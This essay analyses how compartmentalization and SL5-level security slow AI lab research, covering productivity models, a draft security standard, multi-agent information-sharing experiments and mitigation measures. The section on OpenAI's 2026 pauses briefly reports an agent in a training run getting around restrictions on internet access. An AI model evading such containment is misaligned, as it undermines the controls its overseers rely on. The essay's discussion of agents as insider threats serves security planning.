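A lab that loses three months a year could end up permanently three months behind, or fall three months further behind each year, depending on whether discoveries become harder as a field advances. If they do, the lab that has fallen behind has easier discoveries left to make, which stops the gap from growing.

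Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient, and they assume that efficiency triples every year. On those figures, a permanent 26 percent cut in research input would eventually leave the lab's algorithms 26 percent less efficient than they would otherwise be, a total delay of about three months at the normal rate of progress. In the mild case, the delay is about one month.

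But better AI also speeds up AI research, so a lab with weaker models does its research more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. They calculate that if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by 15 percent, progress would accelerate without any added staff or chips. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 percent, about 0.6 of that threshold. Feedback of that strength multiplies the delay by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, bringing it to about two and a half months in the mild case and eight months in the severe case.

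Above the threshold, the efficiency gap would keep widening. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing recently. Compartments would therefore reduce a lab's productivity more when its secrets are most valuable, although the same feedback would help a thief who obtained those secrets.

### What experts and proposed standards say

The planners who have worked most closely with AI companies on strict security expect it to reduce productivity greatly, but don't give a percentage. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which includes security staff from the leading labs. SL5 is the highest of the five levels that RAND defined in 2024 for protecting model weights, and should withstand attacks by the most capable states. In a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*), she said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would bring "prohibitive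 productivity costs". She also thought government clearances were too slow for the industry, and doubted that engineers would move to remote sites to work beside the data centers.

Her group has since published a draft standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The standard gives no estimate of lost productivity, but several of its rules would affect the inputs of the model:

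- The secure network has no outside connections, and staff reach it only from shielded areas without wireless devices. Two authorized people must be present in these areas at all times, so work that takes one person an hour may use two people's time.
- Weights stay in "weight enclaves", where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. The standard bans interactive coding there. Someone studying the inside of a model could no longer change a line and immediately run it again.
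- Each enclave occupies a single building. Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media, so training one model across several sites may be infeasible. A lab with its chips split equally among three sites could then use at most a third of them for any single run.

The last rule reduces usable compute, and *d* does not include that loss. The loss could easily matter more than repeated experiments for a lab with scattered data centers, and not at all for a lab with one large site. Thiergart and colleagues list it among their open questions.

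They also try to limit the harm. Outside the enclaves, researchers can build prototypes quickly and run code that has not passed full human review. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly allow that a lab might protect its weights at RAND's fourth security level and its algorithmic insights at only the second. Few researchers need to copy the weights, but many need to discuss how a model was trained. A lab that made this choice would avoid much of the productivity loss from compartments, but its training recipe would be easier to steal.

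The SL5 standard's acknowledgments name OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, with a note that being named does not imply endorsement. Anthropic expressed doubts about isolated networks in May 2026, which is the closest any lab has come to a public judgment, but it did not estimate the cost.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US science and technology policy think tank, is less concerned about lost speed. It proposes a national effort to develop the tools for SL5 and argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is probably right, but IFP accepts that security and speed conflict once a lab uses the tools. It puts the cost of building highly secure data centers in the tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them. It also notes that a company that invests heavily in security on its own puts itself at a competitive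 disadvantage. A 9 percent loss might be tolerable if every leading lab bore it, but hard for one lab to accept alone.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has shown that its leaders will accept delays of weeks for security. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra would reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that it had also stopped part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned run of that kind until August 28. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent in a training run got around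 restrictions on internet access.

A lab that stops completely for two weeks loses about 4 percent of a year's work, less than half the loss in the mild case. OpenAI stopped only some of its work, and it has not published how many people or chips were idle. These pauses were responses to dangerous capabilities and escaping agents, so they don't measure how much need-to-know rules slow research. They do suggest that a lab whose controls are not ready when it needs them may have to stop work, a loss the model leaves out. The SL5 Task Force's plan for switching on its controls within six months would reduce that risk.

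### When AI agents do much of the work

AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, now do a good deal of the work at these labs. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, though that doesn't mean Claude did most of the research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues, who quote that figure, found no data on how large the share now is.

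AI agents use compute to do researchers' work, so the model should include them as a third input. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for human researchers, 0.5 for experiments and 0.2 for agents. In the severe case, productivity falls by 29 percent if compartments hamper agents as much as people, and by 20 percent if they hamper only people.

When agents speed up a project, approvals take up a larger share of its time. Suppose a project needs ten days of work and two days of approvals, so approvals take a sixth of the time. If agents cut the work to two days and approvals still take two, the project spends half its time waiting. The people who approve requests also work only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Unlike an idle employee, an idle agent draws no salary, and its chips can be used for other work, so waiting mainly delays that one project.

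Much of an AI agent's usefulness comes from searching everything the company has written. An agent with that much access may also leave secrets in a log that many people can read. An agent or code assistant confined to one compartment would be safer, but it could not answer a researcher's questions about another team's training recipe.

Agents also have advantages over people under these rules. A lab can run them in closed environments that no employee would accept. Under the SL5 standard, for example, agents that write and run experiments work in confined machines outside the weight enclaves. A lab can also brief an agent with a page of text at the start of each task, whereas Feynman had to give his team a lecture.

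A lab can also copy an agent and then delete the copy. A person who has worked in two compartments remembers both, so strict regimes have good reason to forbid this. A lab could instead give a temporary agent access to both sets of files and ask it whether the recipe works less well on mathematical text. A person would check the one-line answer before it went to Chen, and the lab would then delete the agent. Chen might have her answer in an hour, and no employee would have learned both secrets. The lab would have to trust the agent while it had access to both, however, and Thiergart argued in her talk that labs should treat AI models as a new type of insider threat.

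### Experiments with agents that each hold part of the facts

If a lab gives each agent only part of the facts, it needs to know whether the agents will combine them. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using the hidden-profile design that psychologists use on human groups. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. They share seven facts that make a route over a bridge or through a tunnel look best. Each agent also has one fact that the others lack, such as that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, the four private facts show that the third option, a hill, is the right choice.

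Li and colleagues ran 65 such tasks on 15 language models. Single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 30.1 percent for groups of agents that each had some of the facts and could talk freely. Human groups did better on three of the tasks, with 38.5 percent correct after discussion, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three agents and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks.

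The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they rarely brought them up or asked for them. Li and colleagues showed this by changing the rules of the discussion on 18 of the tasks.

| Rule for the discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One extra agent summarizes what the others have said | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a reason to doubt the favorite | 80.0% | 72.7% |
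| Each agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

*Consilience* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, still describes existing methods for such groups as partial solutions. It also warns that adding agents or rounds of discussion does not guarantee better reasoning.

The agents were free to share anything, so the results show how poorly a group can share even without compartments. In the earlier formula for missed combinations, *f* is the share of cross-boundary combinations that an open organization would find, and these results imply a low *f* for agents that simply chat. If 40 percent of useful combinations cross a boundary and a summary recovers a quarter of those, an open lab that adopts compartments loses 2 percent of its useful combinations when *f* is 0.3, and 26 percent when *f* is 0.9.

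The tests also overstate how well short exchanges work. In the evacuation task, each agent had only one private fact, so sharing one or two facts was enough to reveal everything. A training team has thousands of facts, and nobody knows in advance which one matters. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better without help.

### Reducing the loss

The mild and severe cases could describe the same lab with and without four measures: boundaries that follow natural divisions of work, a few people with access to several compartments, regular internal talks, and fast approvals. Each figure below shows how one measure would change the severe case's 26 percent loss, with α at 0.4.

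When compartments follow the natural divisions of the work, more of the useful combinations lie inside a single compartment. Raising that share from 0.6 to 0.8 halves *c* and cuts the loss to about 20 percent. The evidence that natural boundaries reduce the loss is mostly historical. Compartments did little harm in the plants at Oak Ridge, where the process was settled, and more among the designers whose problems overlapped. The SL5 standard's boundary around the weights follows the same logic. In research the natural divisions move as projects change, so a lab would have to keep redrawing its compartments and access lists.

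**Cleared integrators** are experienced researchers with access to several compartments, so that they can notice when one team has what another needs. If they doubled the share of cross-boundary combinations that survive, from a quarter to a half, and halved the repeated experiments, the loss would fall to about 19 percent. Oppenheimer's suggestion about the Navy's thermal diffusion plant shows what they can do, but he could make it only after hearing about Abelson's work. In the experiments with agents, an agent that only summarized what the others volunteered helped GPT-4.1 little, while full disclosure nearly solved the problem. Integrators should therefore read the compartments' files as well as attend their meetings.

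Integrators weaken the protection more than any of the other measures. In the battery company, a thief with an even chance of getting into each of three compartments had a one in eight chance of stealing the whole design. If one integrator sees all three and is as easy to compromise as a team, the thief's chance rises to nine in sixteen. If better protection cuts the chance of compromising the integrator to one in ten, the thief's chance falls to about one in five. A lab should therefore have few integrators and guard them well. RAND's highest level bans people from belonging to two of the most sensitive compartments, which would rule out integrators at that level.

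A weekly one-hour internal colloquium would take 2.5 percent of a forty-hour week. If it doubled the share of cross-boundary combinations that survive, as integrators might, the loss would fall to about 22 percent, including that hour. The rule that made each agent share a fact or two and a reason for doubt is better evidence for such meetings than the Los Alamos veterans' testimony. It suggests that the format matters, since free discussion produced almost nothing. A lab could ask speakers to describe what they are stuck on without detailing what works. That would reveal less than the full recipe, although a rival would also like to know which approaches have failed.

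**Fast approvals.** Cutting the average wait for approval from two days to half a day would lower *a* from 20 to 5 percent and the total loss to about 20 percent. This measure has the clearest mechanism and is the easiest to test, because a lab can record how long requests take before and after it puts someone on duty to answer them. Past cases also offer indirect support. Inventors with war contracts, who could ask for permission to share, showed no detectable loss of later invention, and temporary clearances helped Skunk Works start on Have Blue. Faster approvals carry a security risk, because an intruder who has taken over Chen's account would get quick answers too. The person on duty would need to know Chen's work well enough to notice a request that doesn't fit.
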